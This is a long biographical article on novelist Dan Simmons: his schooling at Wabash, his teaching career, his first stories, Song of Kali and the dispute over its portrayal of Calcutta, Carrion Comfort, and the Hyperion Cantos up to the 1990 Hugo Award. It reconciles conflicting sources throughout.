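# Dan Simmons: From Schoolteacher to Author of the Hyperion Cantos

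## Education, teaching and the first published story, 1966–1982

Dan Simmons (1948–2026) was an American novelist who taught elementary school before writing full-time. He wrote horror, science fiction, crime and historical fiction, but readers know him best for the Hyperion Cantos, four science fiction novels published between 1989 and 1997. SF Encyclopedia's *Simmons, Dan* ranks them as the most ambitious space opera (large-scale adventure set across many worlds) since E. E. Smith's Lensman series.

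Four annual prizes recur in Simmons's career. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugo Award, which is for science fiction and fantasy. A panel of judges decides the World Fantasy Award, which is for fantasy and related fiction and is presented at the World Fantasy Convention. The Horror Writers Association gives the Bram Stoker Award for horror writing. Readers of the science fiction magazine *Locus* choose the Locus Award in a poll.

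### Wabash, Philadelphia and St. Louis

Simmons entered Wabash College, a small liberal arts college in Crawfordsville, Indiana, in 1966. He had been passing stories around the classroom since third grade, but he thought himself too much of a realist to plan on writing for a living. His mother died of cancer in May of his first year, and his father died of cancer some months later, by which time Simmons had borrowed all he could. In Wabash Magazine's *A Break in the Action* (1998), he recalled going to the dean of students, Norman Moore, to shake hands and withdraw. Moore called him back from the door, and work-study and a series of grants supported him until he earned a BA in English in 1970. (A 2000 Publishers Weekly profile put both deaths in his first year. Simmons remembered telling Moore that he had loved his year and a half at the college, which better fits the later date for his father's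 death.) He once said that he had resolved when young never to be loyal to any institution, but Wabash College's *Dan Simmons ’70 at Wabash* records that he made one exception, for Wabash.

Simmons and his roommate, Keith Nightenhelser, founded an underground campus paper called *The Satyr*. Nightenhelser described it as really Simmons's project, because Simmons recruited and edited the contributors, who included professors, fraternity members and athletes. In 1970 Simmons helped to organise, and reported on, a student strike against the American incursion into Cambodia. Bert Stern, an English professor, was the first writer to tell Simmons that he, too, was a writer. In his senior year Simmons won a national prize from Phi Beta Kappa, the American honour society for students of the arts and sciences. Descriptions of the prize vary slightly; Pagebound's biographical sketch, *Dan Simmons*,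 lists fiction, journalism and art, which would cover his work on *The Satyr* as well as his stories.

Simmons came to teaching more or less by accident. After his parents' deaths he had nowhere to go in the college vacation, and Walter Fertig, the head of the English department, arranged a place for him on an urban semester in Philadelphia so that he could write. Simmons began to write seriously there. He also helped Steve Brooks, an educator and film-maker, teach film-making to inner-city children, and worked as an aide at a day school for blind children in the Germantown district. He told White in *A Conversation With Dan Simmons* that he had never considered teaching before that. In Philadelphia he also met his future wife, Karen, who later pushed him to attend the conference where his luck changed. He traced his marriage, his teaching and his commitment to fiction back to one phone call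 Fertig made.

After Wabash, he joined an experimental graduate programme for teachers, with eight people in it, at Washington University in St. Louis. His master's thesis examined how television affected children's thinking and IQ. *Sesame Street* was then new and, as Simmons remembered it, even the federal government expected such programmes to raise the IQ of pre-school children. He found instead that inner-city children made early gains, but their scores levelled off by third grade and their ability to learn did not improve. He told White that events had since proved him right, though he cited no later study. The degree, which he took in 1971, qualified him to teach anything from kindergarten to junior college, and he chose elementary school.

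### In the classroom

Simmons taught in Missouri, in Buffalo, New York, and then in Longmont, Colorado, where he settled. Pagebound reports that he spent two years in Missouri and two in Buffalo. In Buffalo he worked for one year as a specially trained resource teacher and for the other as a sixth-grade teacher (ages eleven and twelve). He usually taught sixth grade after that, and said he aimed to keep his pupils children for one more year while teaching them a great deal.

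Simmons had unusual freedom to choose what he taught. He told White that he gave his class standardised achievement tests each September and May, which he paid for himself. As long as the pupils gained an average of five years between the two tests, the principal and the district mostly let him close his door and write his own curriculum. According to his family's obituary on Dignity Memorial, he taught science with Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* and ran simulations in which the class acted out the Cuban Missile Crisis or learned what discrimination does to people. He also worked Greek mythology, film and art into his lessons, and former pupils told him decades later that they still had their notes from his lectures on Black history.

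Simmons devised a writing course, "Writing Well", for his classroom and later shared it with other schools as a language-arts consultant. According to Pagebound, his sixth-graders wrote on average as well as pupils in the third year of high school, about five years ahead of their age. This startling claim comes from Simmons's own side, since he ran the September and May tests and the Pagebound sketch has the tone of an author's official biography. Better outside evidence that he was a good teacher is that the Colorado Education Association gave him awards and he was a finalist for Colorado Teacher of the Year.

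Simmons spent his last four years of teaching on APEX, a programme for gifted pupils that he coordinated, taught and had helped to create. It offered fourth- to sixth-graders a rotating set of very advanced courses, which he compared to university and even postgraduate classes. Its admissions process set APEX apart. The organisers avoided the word "gifted" and did not look for high IQs. Any pupil could apply for any course and took a test of the particular skills it required, so a child could qualify for one subject and not for another. Simmons took the idea from the psychologists Howard Gardner and Robert Sternberg, who argued that intelligence consists of several abilities rather than one.

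The number of pupils who took APEX courses is unknown. Wabash Magazine reported that the programme "served about 15,000 students", but Simmons described a district with about 15,000 pupils who were free to apply, and Pagebound similarly refers to 15,000 "potential" students in nineteen elementary schools. Even that looks high for three year groups, since it would mean nearly 800 children per school, and the figure may well be the enrolment of the whole district. The district closed the programme some time after Simmons left, and he blamed a superintendent in strong terms.

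It is also unclear how long Simmons taught. Both the family's obituary and Quercus' *Dan Simmons*, a publisher's note, give the usual figures of eighteen years in education and a departure in 1987 to write full-time. But he took his master's degree in 1971, only sixteen years before 1987, and including the graduate year in St. Louis would bring the total only to seventeen. Pagebound's breakdown does reach eighteen, with four years in Missouri and Buffalo followed by fourteen in Colorado, but counted from 1971 it runs to 1989, which is also sometimes given as the year he left.

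The confusion seems to start with Simmons, who gave White both figures in a single interview. 1987 is the more credible of the two, because his family gives the same year, SF Encyclopedia dates his teaching to "circa 1971-1987", and people are more likely to misremember a total than the year they left a salaried job. Sources also disagree on how long he taught sixth grade. Publishers Weekly gives ten years at Longmont's Central School, Wabash Magazine gives eleven, and the interview with White gives twelve. The first two agree if the eleven includes his year in Buffalo.

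### The story after lunch

Every day after lunch, Simmons told his class the next part of a long fantasy story while the children coloured in illustrations he had drawn for it. The story began on the first day of school and ended on the last, when, according to his family, many of the pupils were in tears. The story included the Shrike, the killer that Simmons later put into the Hyperion Cantos.

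Simmons told White that he first pictured the Shrike in the winter of 1971, for an epic poem he was writing for fun. In 1972 he worked it into a rambling fantasy for the fourth-graders he was teaching in Washington, Missouri. Some years later he told the story again to sixth-graders in Colorado, for half an hour a day throughout a school year. He gave the length as 180 days on one occasion and 182 on another, or about ninety hours in total. The pupils liked many of the characters, but the Shrike gripped them most. In a favourite scene, Pernica, a "neo-cat" three feet tall, defeated it in single combat.

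No full text survives, because Simmons lost the manuscript when he moved house. It gave him some pleasure that only the children in that one sixth-grade class would ever know how the story ended. "The Death of the Centaur", a story he published in 1990, gives some idea of it. In that story, a teacher much like Simmons tells his pupils a serial at recess about a centaur, a neo-cat and a sorcerer-ape who try to reopen the gateway that once joined their world to others. Unlike Simmons, who finished his tale at least in Colorado, the fictional teacher takes a better job before the school year is over and never gets to tell the ending.

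### Into print

Simmons told stories during the school year and wrote them in the summers, by his own account for up to seventeen hours a day. In August 1979, in a summer house behind his parents-in-law's home in Buffalo, he typed the first paragraph of "The River Styx Runs Upstream", then stopped and thought that this would be his first published story. In the story, he, having lost his own mother at nineteen, wrote about a boy whose father pays to have the boy's dead mother brought back to life. The technicians can revive her body but not her mind, and the family slowly falls apart after she returns.

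Two years of rejection slips followed. Magazines had accepted some of his earlier pieces, but went out of business before they could print or pay for them. "I was killing off all my favorite magazines!" he joked in Voice Media Group's *Fright For Life*, a profile of his fellow writer Edward Bryant. By the summer of 1981 he had had enough. At Karen's urging he signed up for a writers' conference in Colorado, something he had sworn never to do. He meant it as a farewell and planned to write only as a hobby afterward.

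One of the teachers was Harlan Ellison, a celebrated writer and editor known for harshly criticizing bad work. Simmons had not planned to submit anything, and added his story to the pile only because it already held hundreds of manuscripts and Ellison would probably never reach his. After hearing Ellison advise another participant to give up writing and try something like gardening, Simmons hoped even more that his story would go unread. Then Ellison picked up "The River Styx", demanded to know who had dared to submit such a long story to a workshop, and started to cry as he read it. He told Simmons that few people heard the music, and that those who did had to follow it, whether or not they were ever published. He called this more of a curse than a blessing, because it would take up Simmons's time, damage his relationships and probably bring him very little recognition.

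Nearly all of this comes from Simmons, who polished it over many tellings. Ellison gave his own version in his introduction to *Prayers to Broken Stones* (1990), Simmons's first story collection. The blogger parallelprogrammer retold that version from memory in *Hyperion, Dan Simmons, And Life*. In the retelling, Ellison harshly criticizes the other participant's work, calls a break, reads Simmons's story alone in the hallway with tears running down his face, and comes back to ask the class who wrote it. The retelling wrongly makes Simmons a high-school teacher, among other mistakes, so the hallway detail may also be wrong. Simmons's account and the retelling agree on the important details, which are the harsh criticism of the other participant, Ellison's tears, and his verdict in front of the whole room.

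The same day, Ellison told Simmons that he would be attending the Milford workshop the following week. Published science fiction writers criticised one another's manuscripts there, by invitation only. In Wabash Magazine's *An Interview with Dan Simmons ’70* (2019), Simmons remembered a full week of blunt criticism from George R. R. Martin, Connie Willis, Bryant and others whom he had known only by reputation. He called it the sort of door that opens perhaps once in a lucky person's life. He did not regard Ellison as a writing teacher. He said Ellison already knew he could write and simply told him to stop stalling and get published.

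Ellison also wanted the story entered in *Twilight Zone* magazine's first contest for unpublished writers. Simmons drove home and revised it. White, Publishers Weekly and Locus' *Dan Simmons* (1997) report that the story won. Wabash Magazine reports that it tied for first place, as does Simmons in his notes to *Prayers to Broken Stones*, where he estimates that there were around 7,000 entries. The tie is better supported, because Simmons had no reason to understate his success and "won" is an easy way to shorten "tied for first place".

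The magazine printed "The River Styx Runs Upstream" in its April 1982 issue. The issue reached newsstands on 15 February, the day Karen gave birth to their daughter, Jane. Simmons said the coincidence helped him keep his writing in perspective. Around the time of the contest, the magazine *Omni* accepted a second story, "Eyes I Dare Not Meet in Dreams", which drew on his months at the school for blind children in Philadelphia. It came out in September 1982, when Simmons was still teaching.

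## Song of Kali, Carrion Comfort and the move to full-time writing

### A few days in Calcutta

Simmons's first novel, *Song of Kali* (1985), grew out of a trip he made to India in 1977, before he had published anything. He went with a group of educators on a Fulbright, an American government grant for study and teaching abroad. The length of the tour is uncertain. Locus, in a 2002 profile, traced the novel to "a year he spent in India", but no account of his teaching career leaves a gap for a year abroad. Other sources give only the length of his stay in Calcutta (now Kolkata), where the story takes place. His family, on Dignity Memorial, mentions three days, while Edward Bryant, the horror critic and fellow writer who had criticised Simmons's work at Milford, said two and a half. According to Fantasy Literature, Bryant added that Simmons filled "voluminous notebooks" with impressions and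 sketches of the city.

Simmons wrote the novel in the summer vacation of 1982, a few months after his first story appeared. He told White that he did not really want to write a novel yet, but the story kept growing until he gave in. He also credited Peter Straub's *Ghost Story* with making him write his first two horror novels, because he admired its ambition and the way Straub drew on other literature without being heavy-handed. He once stopped work and walked in the mountains for three days, looking for a way to spare a character whose death was the core of the book, but every alternative seemed contrived. He did not name the character when he described this to Wabash Magazine, but the plot suggests that he meant the hero's baby daughter. His own daughter was about six months old that summer.

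No publisher took *Song of Kali* until 1985, when Bluejay Books of New York published it. Simmons blamed the delay on the book's darkness and its failure to follow any genre's formula. Tor published a paperback in November 1986.

### A horror novel with two explanations

According to the plot summary in *Song of Kali by Dan Simmons* (Harris-Fain, 2019), the novel begins when Robert Luczak, an American poet and journalist, travels to Calcutta in the summer of 1977 with his Indian-born wife, Amrita, and their seven-month-old daughter, Victoria. He is looking for M. Das, a great Bengali poet who vanished years earlier and whose name has appeared on new poems. A student tells Luczak about joining the Kapalikas, a cult of the Hindu goddess Kali, and bringing her a drowned man as an offering. The student says that Kali restored the man to life and that he was Das. The Bengali Writers' Union gives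 a more ordinary account, in which Das had a life-changing experience and now lives anonymously in the city in search of new subjects.

Luczak threatens to denounce the new poems as forgeries, and the union arranges a meeting with Das. Das, disfigured by leprosy, says he threw himself into a river and Kali revived him. Luczak suspects Das is insane and a captive. Guessing that Das wants to die, Luczak gives him a revolver hidden in a hollowed-out book. Das shoots himself. Luczak's captors then take him to a temple, where he believes he meets the living goddess. He escapes and returns to his hotel, but a young woman Amrita befriended has stolen Victoria. Days later the police stop a couple at the airport with the baby. She is dead, and the couple have packed her body with jewels to smuggle out of the country.

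After going home to New Hampshire, Luczak takes an interest in guns and flies back to Calcutta on impulse. He imagines a killing spree in the airport but resists the urge and throws his gun away. By the end, he and Amrita have settled in Colorado and are expecting another child.

Simmons told Nightmare Magazine that Song of Kali was not necessarily a supernatural novel, since everything in it "could be explained one way or the other". The plot supports this, because readers learn of each apparent miracle from an unreliable witness: a frightened student, a dying man who may be mad, or Luczak himself, whom his captors have terrorised. Ordinary greed is enough to explain the worst event in the book, what the smugglers do to Victoria, so not believing in Kali gives the reader no relief. The last threat is also human, because Luczak now wants to kill strangers.

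Critics have read the book in opposite ways, and the temple scene allows either reading. Too Much Horror Fiction's *Song of Kali by Dan Simmons (1985)* (2012) describes the story's only true evil as human, never divine. SF Encyclopedia describes an ancient evil that breaks loose, destroys the child and threatens the wider world.

### The World Fantasy Award

*Song of Kali* won the 1986 World Fantasy Award for best novel, presented in Providence, Rhode Island. According to Science Fiction Awards Database's *World Fantasy Awards 1986* (2012), the five judges included the novelists Dean Koontz and Patricia A. McKillip. World Fantasy Convention's *1986* lists the other nominees as Clive Barker's *The Damnation Game*, Peter Carey's *Illywhacker*, Lisa Goldstein's *The Dream Years*, Paul Hazel's *Winterking* and Anne Rice's *The Vampire Lestat*. Simmons and some reference works date the award to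 1985, the year the book came out.

Simmons was the first author to win the World Fantasy Award for a debut novel without sharing the prize. He mistakenly told White that no first novel had ever won before. The World Fantasy Convention lists two winning novels for 1985, Robert Holdstock's *Mythago Wood* and Barry Hughart's *Bridge of Birds*, and *Bridge of Birds* was Hughart's first novel. Wabash Magazine was also wrong in 1998 to call Simmons the only first-time novelist ever to win, since SF Encyclopedia's *World Fantasy Award* lists Patrick Süskind's first novel, *Perfume*, as the 1987 winner.

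### The dispute over Calcutta

Early reviewers mostly admired the setting. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Simmons, Dan 1948- (Richard Simmons)*, Faren Miller called the book "harrowing and ghoulish" in the February 1986 *Locus* and thought it made nightmare very real. A later objection was that Simmons attached the nightmare to a real city and a living religion. His narrator, Luczak, calls Calcutta "too wicked to be suffered", and the grim descriptions rarely stop. On the drive from the airport alone, he sees maimed porters, flooded slums and a boy who throws a dead rat at the windshield.

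Amitabha Mukerjee quoted that drive in 2011 on book excerptise's page about *Song of Kali*, hosted by the Indian university IIT Kanpur. He called the book's Western gaze on the "loathsome ways" of the East a modern colonial narrative, and "quite despicable" from an Indian point of view. He also found the book a page-turner, and was surprised to find good translations of prominent Bengali poets against such a stereotyped background.

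Nicoll (2024) was harsher in *Something Evil*. He regarded Simmons as openly Islamophobic after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asked whether the first novel showed that he had always been prejudiced. He thought the novel caricatured Hinduism so grotesquely that Simmons could not have done any real research. Bryant's report of the notebooks is evidence against that conclusion, though notes on how a city looks and smells don't show that Simmons researched its religion.

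The more specific complaint is religious. A reader who commented on the Too Much Horror Fiction review pointed out that Kali is a fearsome warrior who defends the world against demons. The commenter allowed that Simmons was free to invent a different Kali, but objected that his Indian characters also treat her worship as close to devil worship and that almost all of them come across badly. The misreading has spread beyond the novel. Young's *Kali*, a teaching project subtitled *Cross-Cultural (Mis)Understandings*, lists the book with a plot summary that introduces Kali as an "ancient Indian deity of evil".

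Academics have been as interested in the novel's Western visitor as in Calcutta itself. Raducanu (2016), in *Interrogating Urban Spaces*, compared *Song of Kali* with Paul Theroux's *A Dead Hand*, which is also about a Western male writer in the city. She argued that both heroes blur the line between the *flâneur*, who strolls through a city and observes it, and the *badaud*, who merely gawps.

Admirers answer in two ways. Some simply accept the picture of Calcutta and praise its vivid atmosphere, with which the novel "practically reeks", according to Reed (2025) in *Song of Kali*. Too Much Horror Fiction instead counts xenophobia among the book's subjects, along with fear of women and fear for one's children. On that reading, the disgust is Luczak's, and the story is about where it leads him. The ending supports this, since he nearly commits a massacre and has to recognise the violence as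 his own. But Luczak is the only narrator, and the novel shows little of the city's ordinary life, in which people work, marry and bring up children. A reader can accept that the evil is human and still ask why so many of the people who embody it are Indian.

The Fantasy Literature reviewer, who admired *Song of Kali*, joked that after reading it nobody could pay him to go within 500 miles of Calcutta. An Indian reader who loved the city replied that the book made a beautiful place sound like hell and its people like monsters, and the reviewer apologised for the hyperbole. Simmons left no known reply to criticism of how he portrayed Calcutta. He did tell Nightmare Magazine that critics who called him a racist knew nothing of his work for civil rights, but he was answering attacks on a much later novel, *Flashback*.

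### Carrion Comfort

*Carrion Comfort* began as a novella that *Omni* printed in two parts in September and October 1983, when *Song of Kali* still had no publisher. Simmons took the title from a sonnet by Gerard Manley Hopkins, a poet he had come to love at Wabash. He later expanded the novella into a much longer novel. According to Author Wars' *Carrion Comfort*, the novella's first half became the novel's opening chapter and its second half chapter three.

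The villains are vampires of the mind, mutant humans who can reach into another person's hind-brain, take control of the body and feed on what the victim experiences. Extreme pain nourishes them best, so they have a reason to make their victims kill and die as horribly as possible. Two factions play a game against each other with people as the pieces, and most of these people never learn that they are in it. SF Encyclopedia considers the scientific basis unoriginal but praises the "haunting and virtuoso rationality" with which Simmons works it out.

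He tied the idea to history through Saul Laski, a Jewish prisoner who meets one of these predators in the Nazi extermination camp at Chelmno. Laski survives and, according to OverDrive's summary, spends decades pursuing the secret society behind the evil he met there. By the 1980s he is one of three unlikely heroes fighting it. The premise is a literal version of what happened in the camps, where some people had total power over others and some of them enjoyed it. The heroes survive, but so does the winner of the vampires' game, who is planning a third world war at the end.

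The finished novel ran to nearly 500,000 words. According to Wabash Magazine, the manuscript sat on an editor's desk while the publisher tried to fit it into its marketing plans. Simmons and his wife eventually cashed in their retirement account, bought back the rights for an unknown sum and set out to sell the book elsewhere.

Dark Harvest, a small press in Arlington Heights, Illinois, bought *Carrion Comfort*. It had included Simmons in its anthology *Night Visions 5* the year before. The hardcover came out in February 1989, and Locus lists it at 636 pages and $21.95. Monsen (2021) recounts that one student couldn't afford it and bought the Warner paperback later that year. He then watched the price of the hardcover rise, and bought a copy more than thirty years later.

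In 1990 *Carrion Comfort* won the Bram Stoker Award, the Locus Award for best horror novel and the August Derleth Award, then the British Fantasy Society's prize for best novel. It lost the World Fantasy Award to Jack Vance's *Lyonesse: Madouc*. Stephen King, who became a friend of Simmons, ranked it among the three greatest horror novels of the twentieth century. Suntup Press' *Carrion Comfort* quotes the thriller writer David Morrell, who called the novel one of the few major reinventions of the vampire.

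Still, the publisher had some reason to worry about the novel's size. Library Journal's *Carrion comfort* (2010) praised the pace of the first third, but found that the story then bogged down in intrigue and should have been 500 pages at most. The critic Gary Westfahl thought that Simmons showed off his knowledge in the early novels generally, and that they would have been as powerful at half the length.

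### Leaving the classroom

Simmons gave up teaching, most probably in 1987, while his second novel was in trouble or just out of it. He had one published novel and a major award, but the award had not made it easy to find a publisher for the next book. He was leaving a secure salary and a job he loved, and the retirement account that might have supported him if he failed was spent on *Carrion Comfort*. "It was a huge risk," he told Wabash Magazine, and his family called it "a daring leap". Karen supported the decision and read every page as he wrote it.

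Wabash Magazine says his daughter was two when he left teaching, but that must be a mistake if he left in 1987, because Jane turned five that February. The magazine may have confused his leaving with an earlier stage, since it also reports that he had cut back on teaching before he began to write full-time.

The odds of making a living from fiction were poor. In 1998 the same magazine put the number of Americans who lived entirely by writing it at fewer than 400. By then Simmons was paying more in tax each year than he had earned as a teacher, but he could not have known in 1987 that this would happen. The pressure first eased when his agent found him an advance for two science fiction novels while he was finishing other books.

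### Phases of Gravity

In 1989 Simmons published the horror novel *Carrion Comfort*, the science fiction novel *Hyperion*, and *Phases of Gravity*, a realistic novel about a former astronaut who slowly recovers his sense of purpose. SF Encyclopedia says *Phases of Gravity* may be the first historical novel about the space programme by a science fiction author, although it finds "a moment or two of muffled Transcendence" in the book. The novel is short, which was rare for Simmons after *Song of Kali*. Bantam issued it in paperback under its science fiction imprint, Spectra, even though nothing in it is science fiction in the usual sense.

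After staking his savings on a horror novel, Simmons wrote more horror, but he had promised himself that if he could ever live by writing, he would write whatever he liked. In a 2002 interview with Locus, he compared changing genres to rotating crops, which he said everyone in his native Midwest knew to do. He did not recommend the practice to beginners. Each change of genre meant finding new readers and disappointing old ones, and because bookshop computers tracked sales by genre, an established author counted as a newcomer in a new one.

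## The Hyperion Cantos and the 1990 Hugo Award

### Two novels for a down payment

Simmons wrote his best-known books because he and Karen wanted to buy an old house and needed $25,000 for the down payment. He told White that his agent could get him that much as an advance if he wrote two science fiction novels. In the version he gave Wabash Magazine, the agent began by saying he knew Simmons wouldn't write science fiction, but there was money in it if he did. Simmons answered that he could write two such books in a year, but they took eighteen months. *Carrion Comfort* was still unpublished when he agreed to write them.

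The agent had misjudged him, as Simmons had read and loved science fiction since childhood but had never tried to write a science fiction novel. Doubleday published *Hyperion* in 1989 and *The Fall of Hyperion* in 1990 under its Foundation imprint. Simmons regarded them as one large novel in two volumes. In 1990 the Science Fiction Book Club published them in one book as *Hyperion Cantos*, now the title of the whole series.

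Simmons knew when he finished that much of the story was still untold, but he waited four years before going back to it. Bantam Spectra published *Endymion* in 1996 and *The Rise of Endymion* in 1997. He hated endless sequels and vowed that these would be his last novels set in that universe. He kept the vow, returning only for a shorter work, "Orphans of the Helix" (1999).

### What came from the classroom

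According to his family's obituary on Dignity Memorial, the story Simmons told his pupils after lunch became the Hyperion Cantos. In August 1997, Simmons told the book-review magazine BookPage that he had first created the Hyperion universe for his pupils in Missouri, little by little, at storytelling hour.

His other statements make that hard to accept as it stands. He described the classroom tale as "a sprawling fantasy epic with a cast of thousands", and the Shrike was the only thing he consistently said he took from it. If the tale had become the Cantos, anyone who finished *The Rise of Endymion* would know how the tale ended, but Simmons believed that only his pupils knew. The manuscript is lost, so nobody can compare the two. "The Death of the Centaur", which includes a broken gateway between worlds, suggests that the tale also had linked planets, but Simmons published that story a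 year after *Hyperion* and may have adjusted it to match.

A better-documented source is the story "Remembering Siri", which *Asimov's* magazine published in December 1983. According to HiLobrow's *Vurt Your Enthusiasm (8)* (2024), Simmons wrote that the Cantos grew from a short story about a rebellion on the ocean planet Maui-Covenant, the setting of "Remembering Siri". Merin, a starship crewman, ferries workers to the planet to build a portal linking it to the rest of human space. He falls in love with Siri, who lives there. Time passes more slowly for him when he travels near the speed of light, so on each visit he has hardly aged but she is much older. When he arrives for the eighth time, she has died of old age. The portal is ready to open, and he sabotages it, starting a revolt that cannot succeed.

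Readers of *Locus* nominated the story for best novelette in their 1984 poll. According to Author Wars' *Remembering Siri*, it then went into *Hyperion* almost word for word, with the couple's grandson as the new narrator. The family's sentence is right that the Shrike came from the classroom, but it overstates how much else did. Simmons may have got a rough idea of the setting there, but the interstellar government, the grievance against it and one finished chapter came from the published story.

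### How *Hyperion* works

The novel takes place about seven centuries in the future. A black hole has destroyed Earth, and most people live under the Hegemony, a government of many worlds. Its citizens travel by farcaster, a portal that lets them step from one planet to another. The planet Hyperion has no farcaster. It is home to the Time Tombs, structures that move backwards through time, and the Shrike, which guards them.

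The Shrike is a four-armed metal creature made of blades and thorns. It can control time, so it seems to appear from nowhere and kill in an instant. It is named after a bird that impales its prey on thorns, and it impales people on an enormous steel tree. A church worships it, and pilgrims travel to the Tombs because they believe it will grant one of them a wish, though the rest can expect to die. Simmons keeps its purpose obscure for most of the first two books, which makes it more frightening than an ordinary villain because nobody can bargain with it or guess what it wants. He was fond of the creature, and an eight-and-a-half-foot sculpture of it by Clee Richeson stood outside his house.

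At the start of the book, the Ousters, humans who have altered their bodies to live in space, are about to attack Hyperion. Seven people, one of them carrying a baby, set out on what will probably be the last pilgrimage and agree to tell one another why they have come. Simmons took this structure from Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, in which pilgrims tell stories to pass the journey. Six of the seven tell their stories, but the captain of the living "treeship" that carries them to Hyperion vanishes before his turn.

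Each tale belongs to a different kind of science fiction. The soldier meets a mysterious woman inside battle simulations and follows her into real wars. The poet, who was born on Earth before its destruction, gives a foul-mouthed account of his own career. The scholar's daughter, Rachel, caught a disease at the Tombs that makes her age backwards, and she is now the baby in his arms. The Consul, a former governor of Hyperion, tells the story of Siri.

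The detective's tale was Simmons's first attempt at writing in the style of Raymond Chandler and Dashiell Hammett, which he combined with cyberpunk, science fiction about hackers and computer networks. The detective's client belongs to the TechnoCore, a society of artificial intelligences (AIs) that is officially the Hegemony's ally but actually runs it from inside the farcaster network. The AIs disagree about a plan to build an all-knowing intelligence, in effect a god, and the rival factions want control of whatever is coming out of the Tombs.

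Simmons told White that the structure gave each pilgrim a past, but that its deeper purpose was to celebrate science fiction as a genre. In the SF Encyclopedia, the critic John Clute argues that the tales take apart the ways science fiction builds worlds, much as Chaucer took apart a medieval society that had begun to wane. The comparison suits the plot, because the Hegemony is also near its end. The structure is also awkward to film. Simmons said that no screenwriter had worked out how to tell the story, and KPFA's *Bookwaves/Artwaves* (2026) notes that several attempts failed.

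The novels draw throughout on the English Romantic poet John Keats. *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* share their titles with two long poems he left unfinished, about the old gods of Greek myth losing their place to new ones. Simmons told BookPage that he valued the theme of one power having to give way to another. In the novels, humanity is in the position of the old gods, and the machines may be the new ones. The detective, Brawne Lamia, is named after Keats's fiancée, Fanny Brawne, and his poem "Lamia". Her client is a copy of Keats's personality in a human body. The poet Martin Silenus, like Keats, has an unfinished epic.

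Readers can miss most of this and still follow the plot, and Simmons hoped they could enjoy the books simply as science fiction. Some jokes were for a much smaller audience. *Hyperion* has a Nightenhelser College, named after Simmons's old roommate at Wabash, and *Endymion* has a bishop called Bert Stern.

### The priest's tale

The first pilgrim to speak is Lenar Hoyt, a Catholic priest in an age when the Church has only a few million members. Much of his tale comes from the journal of an older priest, Paul Duré. Duré had hoped to revive the Church by faking archaeological evidence that Christianity reached another planet before humans did. His superiors found out and exiled him, and he chose to look for a lost people on Hyperion.

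He finds the Bikura, who revere the cross, and at first thinks he has discovered real proof of the kind he had once forged. Then he learns that each of them carries a cross-shaped parasite, the cruciform, under the skin. When a host dies, the cruciform rebuilds and revives the body, but each revival is a worse copy of the last. The Bikura are colonists who disappeared centuries earlier. They can't die permanently, and they have become sexless and almost mindless.

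They take Duré to a cave, where he meets the Shrike and receives a cruciform of his own. He cannot cut it out, and the pain becomes unbearable if he tries to leave. The journal stops there. Hoyt searches for him and finds he has nailed himself to a tesla tree, a native plant that stores electricity and discharges it as lightning. For seven years, the tree has repeatedly burned him to death, and the parasite has brought him back each time. When Hoyt touches him, the cruciform falls away and Duré finally dies. Hoyt leaves carrying Duré's cruciform and later joins the pilgrimage to be free of the pain.

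The priest's tale is close to horror, the genre in which Simmons had just spent several years, and it returns to the failed resurrection of "The River Styx Runs Upstream". In the larger novel, it also shows the Shrike at work before anyone explains it, gives Hoyt a reason to travel, and introduces the cruciform, on which the plot of *Endymion* depends. Each of the other tales is also a complete story that introduces a fact that matters later.

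### *The Fall of Hyperion*

*Hyperion* ends before the pilgrims reach the Tombs, as they walk hand in hand across the desert singing "We're Off to See the Wizard". Readers learn what happens to them only in the second book.

Simmons called *The Fall of Hyperion* "a much more conventional narrative", though a complex one. It drops the storytelling frame and is narrated by a second copy of Keats. He attends the Hegemony's leader, Meina Gladstone, as she fights a war, and in his dreams he can see what the pilgrims are doing. The separate tales now fit together. The woman the soldier loved, for instance, is the scholar's daughter Rachel, grown up and travelling back from the future.

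Some of what *Hyperion* led readers to believe turns out to be false. Most importantly, the TechnoCore, not the Ousters, is behind the invasion of the Hegemony's worlds. Gladstone responds by destroying the farcaster network, where the machines live. This ends the Hegemony and cuts its planets off from one another, but it also appears to free humanity from the machines' secret control.

### The Endymion books

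*Endymion* begins almost three centuries later. The Catholic Church, nearly extinct in *Hyperion*, now dominates human space because it can offer believers literal immortality, having learned to use the cruciform without damaging its hosts. Its civil and military arm, the Pax, enforces its rule. Raul Endymion, a former soldier, has to protect a girl, Aenea, the daughter of Brawne Lamia and the first Keats copy. Aenea is a messiah, and the Church considers her a threat.

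Much of the first book is a chase down a river by raft, with an android aboard, in homage to *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. In the second, Aenea goes to the martyrdom she has planned, and her followers drink her blood, which changes them. She teaches that love is a fundamental force in the universe. When the BookPage interviewer, a professor of music, remarked that his own course on the Beatles strayed into similarly "hokey territory", Simmons replied, "Well, I write that way."

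The Endymion books also overturn much of the earlier story. Earth still exists because someone moved it before the black hole could destroy it, and *Endymion* ends there. The TechnoCore survived the loss of the farcasters and is secretly behind the Church's power. The Shrike, which slaughtered people in the first two books, now protects Aenea. Simmons could explain these changes as errors by the poet Martin Silenus, who within the story wrote the Hyperion Cantos as an epic about the pilgrimage.

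Simmons told *Locus* in 1997 that it could be "a dirty trick" for a writer to continue a tale and reveal that an apparently honest account was unreliable, and that this sometimes irritated him as a reader. He admitted that he had done it in *The Fall of Hyperion* and would do more of it in *The Rise of Endymion*. He hoped it would feel like finally getting a clear view of the preceding three books, rather than like a trick.

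Whether it does probably depends on what a reader valued in the first pair. SF Encyclopedia admires the whole design but says *Hyperion* was "in effect, a shell game" and the destruction of the farcasters a gimmick. Gladstone's decision, the climax of *The Fall of Hyperion*, has less force once the reader learns that the machines survived it. Silenus's grief for Earth loses force too. However, the later books give the cruciform and the Shrike a place in one long plot.

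### The Hugo and other awards

*Hyperion* won the 1990 Hugo Award for Best Novel at ConFiction, that year's World Science Fiction Convention, held in The Hague from 23 to 27 August. Fancyclopedia's *1990 Best Novel Hugo* dates the presentation to 26 August. The other nominees were George Alec Effinger's *A Fire in the Sun*, Orson Scott Card's *Prentice Alvin*, Poul Anderson's *The Boat of a Million Years* and Sheri S. Tepper's *Grass*. Doubleday Foundation had published three of the five nominees, including *Hyperion*. According to Science Fiction Awards Database's *Hugo Awards 1990*, Gary Ruddell's cover for *Hyperion* competed in a special artwork category that the convention had added for one year. It lost to Don Maitz's cover for *Rimrunners*.

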